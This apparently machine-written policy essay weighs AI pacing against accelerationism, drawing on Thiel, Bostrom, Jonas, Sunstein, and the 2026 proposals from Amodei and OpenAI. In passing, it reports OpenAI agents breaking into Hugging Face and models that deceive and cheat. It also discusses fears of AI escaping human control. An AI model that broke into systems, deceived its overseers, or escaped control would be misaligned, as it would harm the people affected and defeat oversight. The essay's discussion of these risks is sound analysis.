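The essay also lists people whom earlier Christians suspected of being the Antichrist, among them Muhammad, Peter the Great, several popes and Franklin D. Roosevelt. That history seems a good reason to be modest about identifying the Antichrist now. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, explains that Thiel sees the Antichrist's legionnaires as naive rather than wicked, but objects that the theory still prevents debate. If regulators serve the Antichrist without knowing it, nobody can discuss with them in good faith whether a particular rule is good.

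### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Thiel's fear does have a real target. Bostrom's image of the urn comes from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), in which he also asks what a civilisation could do if it drew a black ball. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, which is ours, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things nearly everyone condemns, nor can they reliably solve global problems that need every state to cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that almost any outcome will appeal to somebody.

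Bostrom's main thought experiment is "easy nukes", in which physicists discover that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with materials found in an ordinary house. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about eight thousand such people today. Arresting them after an attack would be too late, so he considers what it would take to stop them beforehand. He imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that hangs round the neck. Software monitors the feeds and alerts human officers when somebody seems to be assembling a weapon.

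Bostrom presents the tags as something a world with easy nukes might need, but he does not recommend introducing them, and he acknowledges that a tyrant could use such a system. He also does not want to stop all science, which he thinks is hardly feasible. But he argues that strong preventive policing and strong global governance could stabilise a vulnerable world, and readers can find that frightening without misreading him.

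How far this applies to AI depends on what it takes to build a dangerous system. Training a frontier model takes enormous data centres and specialised chips from very few suppliers, so an inspector can watch a handful of companies and leave everybody else alone. That is a good answer to the privacy worry for now, but the situation could change. If training becomes cheap, or if a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model for anyone to download, preventing misuse would mean watching home computers, and the freedom tag would start to look relevant. Supporters of pacing who value privacy should therefore say what they would do when the number of people able to build such systems grows from five to five million.

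### The pope and the investor

Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, is about AI. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) describes its theme as "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, 135 years to the day after *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's response to the factories of the industrial age. That letter defended private property and rejected socialism, but it also told states to protect workers from employers who held all the bargaining power. The tradition Leo XIV ties his letter to thus allows governments to restrain powerful owners without abolishing ownership or creating one authority over everybody. Thiel's choice between the Antichrist and Armageddon leaves little room for this position.

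Thiel and Pope Leo have mostly argued at a distance. Chua-Eoan (2026) reports in *Peter Thiel's Antichrist Tour Steps onto the Pope's Turf* that Leo and the Pontifical University of St. Thomas Aquinas distanced themselves from Thiel's interpretation when he lectured in Rome. Lichtenberg mentions reports that Thiel has since extended his theory to Leo, arguing that the pope's openness to regulating AI makes him an unwitting helper of the Antichrist.

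The July essay does not make that accusation. It never names Leo, and its hero is Benedict XVI. In Thiel and Wolfe's reading, Benedict believed he was living in the end times but said so too quietly. They are suspicious of the liberal theologian Hans Küng, who hoped the world's religions would share an ethic because he thought nations could not have peace without one. They compare him with the Antichrist in a story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, a humane and popular author who promises universal peace and prosperity. Lichtenberg finds regulatory regimes and AI oversight in the essay, but it mentions neither. Thiel draws the link to AI regulation in his lectures.

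Theologians have answered Thiel with theological arguments. The Appia Institute's *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate of U.S. Catholicism* (2026) argues that he misunderstands Benedict. In *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!* (2025), the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver takes up the idea that Christians need a *katechon*, a political power strong enough to hold the Antichrist back. He draws on René Girard, who taught Thiel at Stanford and saw great danger in any new union of church and state. The objection doesn't depend on theology, because a state strong enough to hold off a world empire would be well placed to become one. Chua-Eoan finds it paradoxical that Thiel fears a global empire while favouring a technological system to restrain evil.

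### Gatekeepers

Most people who accuse cautious companies of a power grab expect safety rules to create a small class of gatekeepers who decide what everyone else may build or use, with large firms either belonging to this class or protected by it. Economists call this regulatory capture. George Stigler, who made the idea famous in 1971, thought that an industry usually acquires its regulation and has it designed for its own benefit.

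A large company can benefit from regulation without bribing anyone. Suppose every developer of a powerful model must pay two million dollars for an audit. A company with ten billion dollars in revenue can easily afford that, but a start-up with twelve employees may have to close, leaving the large company with one fewer competitor.

Vice President JD Vance made this argument at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, long before Amodei called for pacing. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. That is a reasonable question to put to Amodei. Trump's objection about China is different because it would apply even if the rules treated every American company fairly.

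The suspicion spread so widely after Amodei's September essay that Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published a rebuttal, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He sorts the critics by the motive they allege. Some think the companies are advertising, since a machine capable of killing everyone must also be capable of routine work such as accounting. Others think talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms, such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular theory is that the companies seek regulatory capture. Alexander considers all of these theories "clearly false" and gives three reasons.

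**Independent experts are just as worried.** Alexander cites a survey in which most of the AI researchers who replied, largely academics, saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe. He also points to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest prize for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Both began warning the public in 2023. Alexander says neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but this overstates Hinton's independence, since by Alexander's own account he had to leave Google first. His examples of people who risked or gave up money are stronger, because someone trying to raise a company's share price would not usually give up their shares. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about two million dollars in equity when he left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he resigned from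 Anthropic in September 2026.

**The company leaders were worried about AI before they had companies.** In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, he joined Yudkowsky and others in a discussion about superintelligence destroying humanity, the record of which runs to 62 pages. In 2017, when he worked at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which developers would neglect safety. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested that AI laboratories might form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win.

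It is also plausible that the plots would be "incredibly dumb". A company has cheaper ways to sell software than telling the world its product could kill everybody, which invites lawsuits, hostile regulators and nervous customers. It also cannot know in advance whether the resulting law will favour it.

Together these arguments make a deliberate hoax very unlikely. They are a much weaker answer to Vance, because a rule can protect large companies even if everyone who asked for it was sincere. The economist Bruce Yandle described this pattern in 1983, using the example of laws that close liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists support the laws because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers support them because they sell more when the shops are shut. Alexander has shown that Amodei is sincere, like the Baptists, but that leaves open whether Anthropic would also profit from AI rules, like the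 bootleggers.

The story about Hedley shows that Amodei did not invent his fears to suit his business, but it also supports Thiel's argument a little. People at OpenAI were discussing a group of laboratories answering to an international body in 2017, and that is the sort of institution Thiel warns about. Good intentions do not reassure him, because the Antichrist he describes looks like a humanitarian.

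So the charge has to be tested against the details of each rule, including whom it exempts and whether it lets others catch up. California's 2025 law on frontier AI reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a law meant to shut out start-ups. But an agreement under which the leading companies slow down together, and nobody else may catch up, would preserve their lead. Competition law exists partly to prevent such agreements between rivals, and an exception for safety would need clear limits and an end date.

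### Who profits

Nearly everyone in this argument has a financial stake in it. Amodei and his colleagues own shares in a company that might gain from rules its competitors cannot meet, though it would lose if the rules slowed its own models. Yann LeCun, who shared the prize with Hinton and Bengio and is not worried, runs an AI company worth three billion dollars, by Alexander's figure. Andreessen's firm invests in AI. Thiel made the first outside investment in Facebook and has backed dozens of AI companies, and Lichtenberg observes that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate him. Joe Lonsdale, who defends Thiel in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, founded Palantir with him. Palantir sells surveillance and data-analysis systems to governments, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of an all-seeing state.

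Even so, Lichtenberg thinks that Thiel's theology may be sincere, and Amodei deserves the same benefit of the doubt. Critics who dismiss Amodei because of his shares would have to dismiss Andreessen for the same reason. The views of people with little to gain either way, such as retired scientists and academics without consulting contracts, deserve somewhat more weight, as do those of anyone who argues against their own interest.

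### Who is being distrusted?

Precautions about AI affect at least four parties, and the accusation of distrust fits some of them better than others.

An audit is aimed at developers. It may reflect distrust, or it may only be a routine check of the kind that banks and airlines accept every year.

International limits are aimed largely at rival states. American officials openly doubt that China would keep an agreement to slow down, and Chinese officials presumably have the same doubt about America. A treaty with inspections lets each side restrict itself without having to trust the other. Refusing any treaty because the other side would cheat shows even more distrust.

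Tests for dangerous behaviour examine the machine rather than people. Distrust in Hawley's sense does not apply to a model that has made no commitment to anyone. Engineers simply have not yet found it reliable, as with a new bridge before its load test.

The charge that caution distrusts the public arises when a rule limits what ordinary people may do with AI. If a company's model refuses to explain how to make a virus more infectious, it refuses curious students as well as terrorists. Most people can accept this for the same reasons they accept a pharmacist's locked cabinet. A ban on publishing model weights goes further, because it also takes away people's ability to study a model, change it and run it without anyone's permission. The hardest rule to defend is one that keeps a powerful system from the public while officials and a few companies use it freely. The people who make such a rule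 have decided that they themselves can be trusted. They may be right, but they owe everyone else evidence that outsiders can check.

### What people say they want

If caution expressed distrust of the public, one might expect the public to resent it. American polls from 2025 point the other way.

Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in AI, surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025. They asked whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9% chose speed.

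In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more concerned or more excited. Half were more concerned, 10% were more excited, and 38% felt both equally. The question measures mood, so someone worried about cheating in schools could answer "more concerned" without having any view about superintelligence.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, asked 2,000 adults a more pointed question that autumn. Sixty-four per cent said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. About 5% wanted it developed as fast as possible. The Gallup result is probably the better guide, because a campaigning organisation chose this question and "proven safe" is an attractive phrase.

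None of these questions asked people to weigh caution against what it would delay. Answers might change a good deal if pollsters asked how many months people would accept waiting longer for a cancer treatment. The polls also cover only one country, whose citizens cannot consent on behalf of anyone else.

Still, they make it hard to argue that an elite is imposing a slowdown in AI on the public out of contempt. A government that inspects the companies because its citizens ask it to is taking them at their word. An accelerationist may answer that people have been frightened into asking, and Thiel's theory almost requires that answer, since his Antichrist comes to power through people's fear and gratitude. But an accelerationist who gives that answer is assuming that ordinary people can't be relied on to judge their own interests.

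Public support for restricting AI does not make the restrictions fair. A majority can unfairly distrust a minority, and voters might happily forbid foreigners to use powerful models. Public support also does not answer the worry about power. People can freely vote for an authority that they later cannot control, and they may want AI companies restrained, but not by the companies' friends. The people who administer a popular law can therefore still betray the public by overstepping their task, as Baier's babysitter did.

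### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has tried to design a form of caution that needs no gatekeepers. In *My Techno-Optimism*, a reply to Andreessen's manifesto published in November 2023, he agreed that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it usually costs lives. But he thought AI might be an exception. He feared that AI could escape human control, and also that a government could use that danger as an excuse to take control itself.

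Buterin's proposal is "d/acc", where the *d* stands mainly for defensive, but also for decentralised and democratic. He argues that people should speed up the technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, instead of slowing everything down. He likes the example of Switzerland, whose mountains helped its people govern themselves by making the country hard to invade. Modern equivalents would include better ventilation and air filters, which make a pandemic less likely whoever starts it, and software mathematically proven to be free of certain flaws. If ordinary people and small countries could defend themselves, there would be less need for anyone to watch everybody.

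This answers both Bostrom and Thiel, at least for some dangers. Clean indoor air makes a city safer from an engineered virus without requiring anyone to wear a freedom tag. People who disagree about the chance of catastrophe can also work on it together, since air filters are worth having even if superintelligence never arrives.

The first weakness is that much of AI becomes defensive or offensive only when somebody uses it. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the owner who wants to repair them and the attacker who wants to exploit them, and which of them gains more may depend on who has it first. Someone would have to judge that, which brings back a gatekeeper. Another weakness is that private investors tend to underfund technologies whose benefits are hard to sell. A company can sell chatbot subscriptions, but cleaner air benefits everyone who breathes it, including people who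 did not pay. Governments can fund such work, but they have been slow to do so.

The most serious weakness of d/acc concerns AI that is far cleverer than its opponents. Mountains help defenders because invading soldiers have to cross them, but nobody knows what would give defenders a similar advantage against an AI that could find weaknesses they had never thought of or persuade them to let it in. Defences would also have to be ready before the attacker was, and d/acc by itself does nothing to slow the attacker down.

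Buterin has recognised this. In a January 2025 essay, he suggested making users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. If liability were not enough, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would keep running only if they received signatures every week from three international bodies. The same signatures would work for every chip, so these bodies could not shut down one country's machines and spare another's.

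The design removes favouritism, which is a large part of what people dislike about gatekeepers. But three international bodies could still switch off most of the world's advanced computing, and someone would have to choose their members.

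## The case that careful handling is owed to humanity

Buterin is willing to consider switching off most of the world's advanced computers because he thinks people may need the protection. The argument is that when something could badly hurt a person we value, we handle it with care. A father keeps the bleach on a high shelf because he loves his daughter, and nobody accuses him of turning against her. If advanced AI could hurt everyone, handling it carefully is a way of valuing everyone, and cautious people are being loyal to humanity.

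This answers the charge of betrayal well, because betrayal means knowingly breaking faith, but it is a poor guide to what to do. A father who never lets his daughter swim or cross a road also acts out of love, and she is worse off for it. An accelerationist who wants cures for the sick can claim to be loyal too. Several philosophers have therefore tried to work out which dangers are so bad that avoiding them should come before anything we might gain.

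### Jonas and the forbidden wager

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979, English edition 1984), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that older moral rules dealt mainly with neighbours and contemporaries because people had little power over anyone else. Technology now lets people change the conditions of life for those not yet born. He therefore proposed a new rule, that people should act so that the effects of their actions are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life".

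Jonas models responsibility on a parent's duty to a newborn child. The baby cannot bargain with or repay anyone, yet whoever has the power to meet its needs has a duty to do so. If he is right, responsibility comes from power and does not require an appointment. This matters to whether anyone can betray humanity, because humanity has never appointed anyone to act for it. A company able to endanger everyone would owe everyone care because of that power alone, and so would a government able to keep a cure from the sick.

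Jonas admitted that nearly every action gambles with something that belongs to other people, so a rule against all such gambles would forbid us to act. But he held that nobody may stake the existence of humanity. In his view, a statesman may risk his nation's survival in a war to avoid its destruction or enslavement, but not to make it richer. He reasoned that people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. He also held that humanity has no right to suicide, even if an individual perhaps does.

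He also told decision-makers to give a forecast of disaster more weight than a forecast of bliss. He reasoned that evolution works by small steps and can survive its mistakes, while technology takes large, fast steps and then becomes hard to stop. Taken literally, this advice would let anyone with a frightening enough forecast halt anything, so it needs some test of which forecasts are credible.

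Accelerationists can also use the example of the statesman. If humanity is already in mortal danger from pandemics or nuclear war, and only AI can save it, then building AI quickly is like the wartime gamble that Jonas allows. But the danger would have to be so urgent that spending a few more years on caution would make humanity less likely to survive. The hope of curing cancer would not justify the gamble, because humanity has always lived with cancer, although a patient might reasonably find that reply cold.

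### Gardiner's conditions

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher at the University of Washington, offered a more exact test in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He starts from maximin, a rule that tells people to compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a rule for everyday life it is hopeless. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out that someone who followed it would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane might crash on the way. Gardiner's idea, which he takes from John Rawls, is that maximin is nevertheless reasonable when three conditions hold together:

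- The people deciding have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care little about anything they could gain beyond what the safe option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

He adds that the outcomes must be realistic, so that nobody can invoke the principle by inventing a far-fetched disaster.

AI seems to meet the condition about probabilities. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone, while some researchers put the chance below 1%, and we have no record from earlier civilisations to check these estimates against. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives another reason to distrust any single figure. The size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so he rejects the picture of it as a roll of "grim cosmic dice". Still, partial ignorance may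 not call for maximin. If every informed estimate lay above the threshold at which the harbourmaster should hold the boat, she could decide without knowing which estimate was right.

The condition that people have little to gain beyond the safe option is much more doubtful. It fits a rich man deciding whether to gamble his house for a second fortune. But Amodei says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the first of his essays on pacing, that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. For families like his, the gains matter a great deal.

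A supporter of pacing can reply that a delay only postpones the cures. Getting a cure in 2034 instead of 2032 makes little difference to humanity's long-term prospects, but a patient who dies in 2033 misses it entirely. Whether AI meets the condition therefore depends on whether we consider the species or each person in it, and Gardiner's principle doesn't specify which. A permanent ban fails the condition either way, unless nobody could ever build the technology safely, because then the ban would give up no gains.

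People could hardly accept extinction. But maximin compares options by their worst outcomes, and the worst outcome of going slowly might be a permanent dictatorship run by whoever built superintelligence first. Extinction may still be worse, but maximin then requires weighing two terrible outcomes rather than treating caution as safe.

### Sunstein's objection

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this difficulty defeats the strong form of the precautionary principle, because the principle ends up forbidding every option, including doing nothing. Approving a new drug may expose patients to side effects, but withholding it may leave them to die of their disease, so a rule against any choice that might cause harm forbids both. Sunstein thinks the rule appears to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They focus on dangers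 that come easily to mind, feel losses more keenly than missed gains, and tend to trust nature more than they should.

Films have made killer robots easy to picture, while hardly anyone pictures a patient who dies because the drug she needs hasn't been discovered. But the same psychology can also make people too relaxed. Humanity has never gone extinct, so we have no memory of extinction, and that alone will make it hard for many people to take seriously.

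Sunstein answers most of this objection himself by replacing the strong principle with an "anti-catastrophe principle". Under it, people should pay special attention to the worst case when a danger is catastrophic and they cannot assign it a probability. They must also consider the precaution's downsides, including any catastrophic dangers it creates. This narrower rule no longer forbids everything. A delayed drug is a tragedy for the people who needed it, but it does not end civilisation, so the rule would not treat the delay and human extinction as equal reasons for stopping.

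The restricted rule gives a clear answer only when one option is much more likely than the others to end in catastrophe. It is hard to see what catastrophe a six-week delay at one company could cause. If the United States stopped all AI research for ten years while China continued, the answer would be much less clear.

### Consent

People may risk their own lives more freely than they may risk other people's. A climber may choose a dangerous route for herself, but she may not tie a sleeping stranger to her rope. Developers who build AI that they think might kill everyone are in effect taking that risk on behalf of eight billion people, most of whom don't know about it.

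A rule against imposing any risk without consent would be far too strict, because every driver puts pedestrians at some risk without asking them. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offered a more workable rule in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He thinks it is acceptable to expose a person to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Traffic more or less meets this standard, because the pedestrian also takes buses and may one day need an ambulance, speed limits restrain drivers, and insurers pay her if a car hits her.

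Advanced AI might well work to everyone's advantage if the hopes for medicine are justified. It is harder to defend as fair, because so far a few companies have largely decided for themselves how much risk to run, and no insurer could compensate anyone for extinction. Hansson's rule does not prohibit AI as such, but it gives developers a reason to want binding rules that others have helped write.

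Accelerationists can answer that sick people have not consented to delay either. They are right, and a ban that blocks a willing developer imposes that delay on patients. Nobody can get the agreement of every person on Earth, so the nearest substitute is a public decision in which everyone, including patients, has a say. One country's decision still binds, or endangers, people who cannot vote there.

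### Jacob Coxon turns the charge around

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". He said they were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

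Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears* reports Coxon's explanation of why people who fear AI keep building it. He thinks many people at OpenAI have not really taken in what is at stake. People at Anthropic understand it well, he says, but believe nobody else will act responsibly and so they must get there first. In posts that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish, he makes the argument from consent as a former insider, calling this an arrogant gamble that nobody should launch from a private company's Slack, its staff messaging service.

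Two current Anthropic employees replied in agreement. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, said that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

Does this amount to betrayal? Anthropic has invited the public to rely on its care, most recently by promising to put safety before speed when the two conflict. People have a great deal to lose if the company endangers them, and by Coxon's account its staff know this. But his evidence doesn't show a broken promise. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, though he feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". Mills also reports that Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested,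 though he still has equity in OpenAI.

One could answer that a company betrays people by building something it believes might kill them, whatever it has promised. Anthropic argues that others would build it anyway, so a careful company reduces the total risk. The argument may be sound, but every company in the race can use it, and the race gets faster each time another one does. Amodei concedes part of this when he writes that being ahead "accelerates the field".

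Coxon does not think the race is inevitable. He is hopeful that American companies can reach agreements, and he thinks the summer's incidents have made this easier. He is less hopeful about avoiding a global race, and thinks that doing so may require measures with serious drawbacks, such as a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

### Amodei's two essays

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published the first essay, which gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems had begun to help build their successors. The second is that he thought the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers,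 and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would host embedded evaluators, much as some banks already host their supervisors. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach and verify agreements with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he still wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China.

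Amodei also addresses the accelerationists' best question, which is how anyone would use the extra time. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study why and how to prevent it. He believes that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of ability would let researchers greatly reduce the risk. His prediction is uncertain because research is hard to schedule, but it gives the delay a purpose, and others can check whether the research is achieving it.

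The essay of 30 November turns the idea into an outline for a law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies would assess a model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally and when they release it. They would also disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency, or outsiders it approves, would test and audit models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the authorities could block its release, its internal use or its training.
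3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
4. After a large advance in ability, a company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to make its successors more capable. The regulator could extend the wait.
5. A model above a given level of ability would have to meet safety and security standards suited to that level, or the authorities could stop its training or deployment.

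States could pass stricter laws in most areas. A company that obeyed the federal law would still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care.

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). If every new model had to wait 90 days before helping to build the next, there could be at most four rounds of improvement a year. A 60-day wait would allow at most six, and Anthropic's own 14-day trial at most 26. The rule limits how often AI can improve itself but not how much it improves each time. A company could also try to avoid the wait by making many advances, each too small to count.

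Anthropic has moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January 2027, and will postpone it again if security and alignment are not good enough by then. Smaller research projects continue. The company has moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than a hundred others. Lotz reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 5% that day, so the delay does not seem to have alarmed investors.

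Amodei still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that. The worry about authoritarian states counts against an American pause but not against one that included China, and the benefits count against a long pause much more than a short one. His position therefore depends heavily on his belief that AI can be built safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in his newsletter, thezvi, that Amodei does not explain why he holds that belief or how he would find out if it were false. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if everybody took part.

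### OpenAI's proposed limit

On the day Amodei published his second essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, issued an OpenAI statement titled *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become "relative to people", which could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman had said in September that OpenAI was on "Team Humanity". He wrote that he loves technological acceleration "but I love people more", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

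Altman and Brockman go further than Amodei's outline in thinking that people might lose control of even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. On that view, good behaviour alone would not justify building a more intelligent system.

They would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of ten. Perplexity is precise and easy to compute, but it can miss important gains in ability. Training a model by rewarding it for finishing tasks may make it much better at breaking into computers without making it better at predicting ordinary prose. OpenAI therefore wants to combine perplexity with other tests, and to make the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

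The statement says OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. Altman had already told the United Nations Security Council that nobody should train an AI system without a strong case that it will stay under human control. People can fairly hold the company to these public commitments. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* mentions a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models after their leaders had called for a slower pace. This is not necessarily hypocrisy, since pacing never meant stopping, but it shows that a call for pacing rules out little.

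### The bans

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive regulations. According to Common Dreams (2026), Sanders compared the AI race to driving toward a cliff, where the driver has to brake rather than just ease off the gas.

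The comparison to a cliff assumes that everyone can see where the danger begins. Computers surpassed people at arithmetic long ago and at chess in the 1990s, so a law against surpassing human abilities would have to specify which abilities count and who measures them. An American law would also leave the rest of the world free to continue.

Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban. They argue that developers grow AI systems by training them instead of designing them part by part, so nobody can check what a system is aiming at. They also think humanity would get no second attempt after a failure with superintelligence. If both claims are true, audits cannot help much. In their book they therefore suggest that an international authority should monitor anyone who owns more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024, and that governments should forbid the publication of research into more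 powerful techniques. A ban might require a chip limit this low once small groups could build dangerous systems.

Jonas's rule fits this proposal better than it fits pacing. If building superintelligence gambles with humanity's existence, no benefit justifies it, and waiting 90 days first doesn't change that. Amodei has to argue that careful development can make the risk so small that it is no longer that kind of gamble.

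### Critics who find pacing too weak

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, thinks the proposed waiting periods are too short. He believes that Amodei opposes full recursive self-improvement but would let the industry come dangerously close to it, and that nothing in the plan would keep progress from speeding up dramatically. His concern has some basis, because the waiting periods would still allow four rounds of improvement a year, which could be too many if each one is large.

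Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, object to Amodei's plan for officials to judge models one at a time because, they argue, neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. Companies might then carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". If Westover and Sheffield are right, a weak test could be worse than none, because people stop worrying about a danger once an official has signed off on it. Officials could refuse approval whenever the tests are inconclusive, but this would amount to a ban if the tests are always inconclusive.

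Mowshowitz supports most of the five principles but doubts they would have much effect. A company could write a risk report that satisfied the law and told readers very little. He also says embedded evaluators have not received quite the access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, likes the November essay but does not trust Anthropic. He says the only federal bill the company's lobbyists have supported was an industry draft in October. According to Common Dreams, the draft would have overridden some state laws and kept the government from blocking a dangerous model unless catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei says enacting his principles will be one of his top priorities, but Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws. He proposes testing this by writing the bill Amodei describes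 and seeing whether the company supports it.

The conduct Bullock alleges is closer to betrayal than what Coxon alleges. A company that publicly asks for a law invites people to believe it will work for that law. If it knowingly lobbied to prevent the same law, and people went without protection as a result, it would have betrayed their trust. The October draft does not prove this, because Amodei published the principles afterwards and companies can change their positions. Anthropic's response to the next bill will be better evidence.

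### A conservative case for going slowly

In December 2026 Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, a conservative US think tank, argued for caution on grounds that don't depend on superintelligence. He describes a government adviser who wanted to let AI spread first and fix problems as they appeared, and who called this the conservative approach. Littlejohn thinks the adviser was treating society as software. A company can patch an app after a bad release, but that doesn't undo the app's effects on a generation of children who grew up with it.

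Littlejohn appeals to Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century critic of the French Revolution, who held that things are much easier to break than to put back together. The person proposing a radical change should therefore bear the burden of proof. Littlejohn finds the same thought in the Elizabethan theologian Richard Hooker, who told church reformers that they had to take the role of plaintiff. The activists at Wingspread also wanted the burden to fall on those proposing the change.

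He complains that AI companies have made the whole of society their laboratory, and he insists that Americans are "free citizens and not passive test subjects". That makes going slowly a matter of self-government as well as safety. Even if every model behaved as its makers intended, schools, courts and families would need time to adapt. He borrows the economic historian Karl Polanyi's point that people who cannot stop a change may still be able to choose its speed, which often matters as much as its direction.

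A familiar weakness of the argument is that existing arrangements also do harm, and the people they harm have less reason to be patient. Burke's rule would have protected some bad institutions as well as good ones. The rule also restrains sudden change better than gradual change, so a company that released slightly better models every month could claim to follow it. Littlejohn would probably answer that small steps are cautious only if people can reverse them. He does not want simply to shout "stop", because he expects the AI race to overwhelm anyone who tries.

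### Leaving things unbuilt

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, questions whether the race is that unstoppable. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she observes that restraint is usually ordinary, as when researchers drop projects or funders turn down proposals, yet people talk about slowing AI as if it meant sabotage or a world government. Countries have largely avoided human cloning and the genetic modification of babies, although some of this work might have given them an advantage over rivals.

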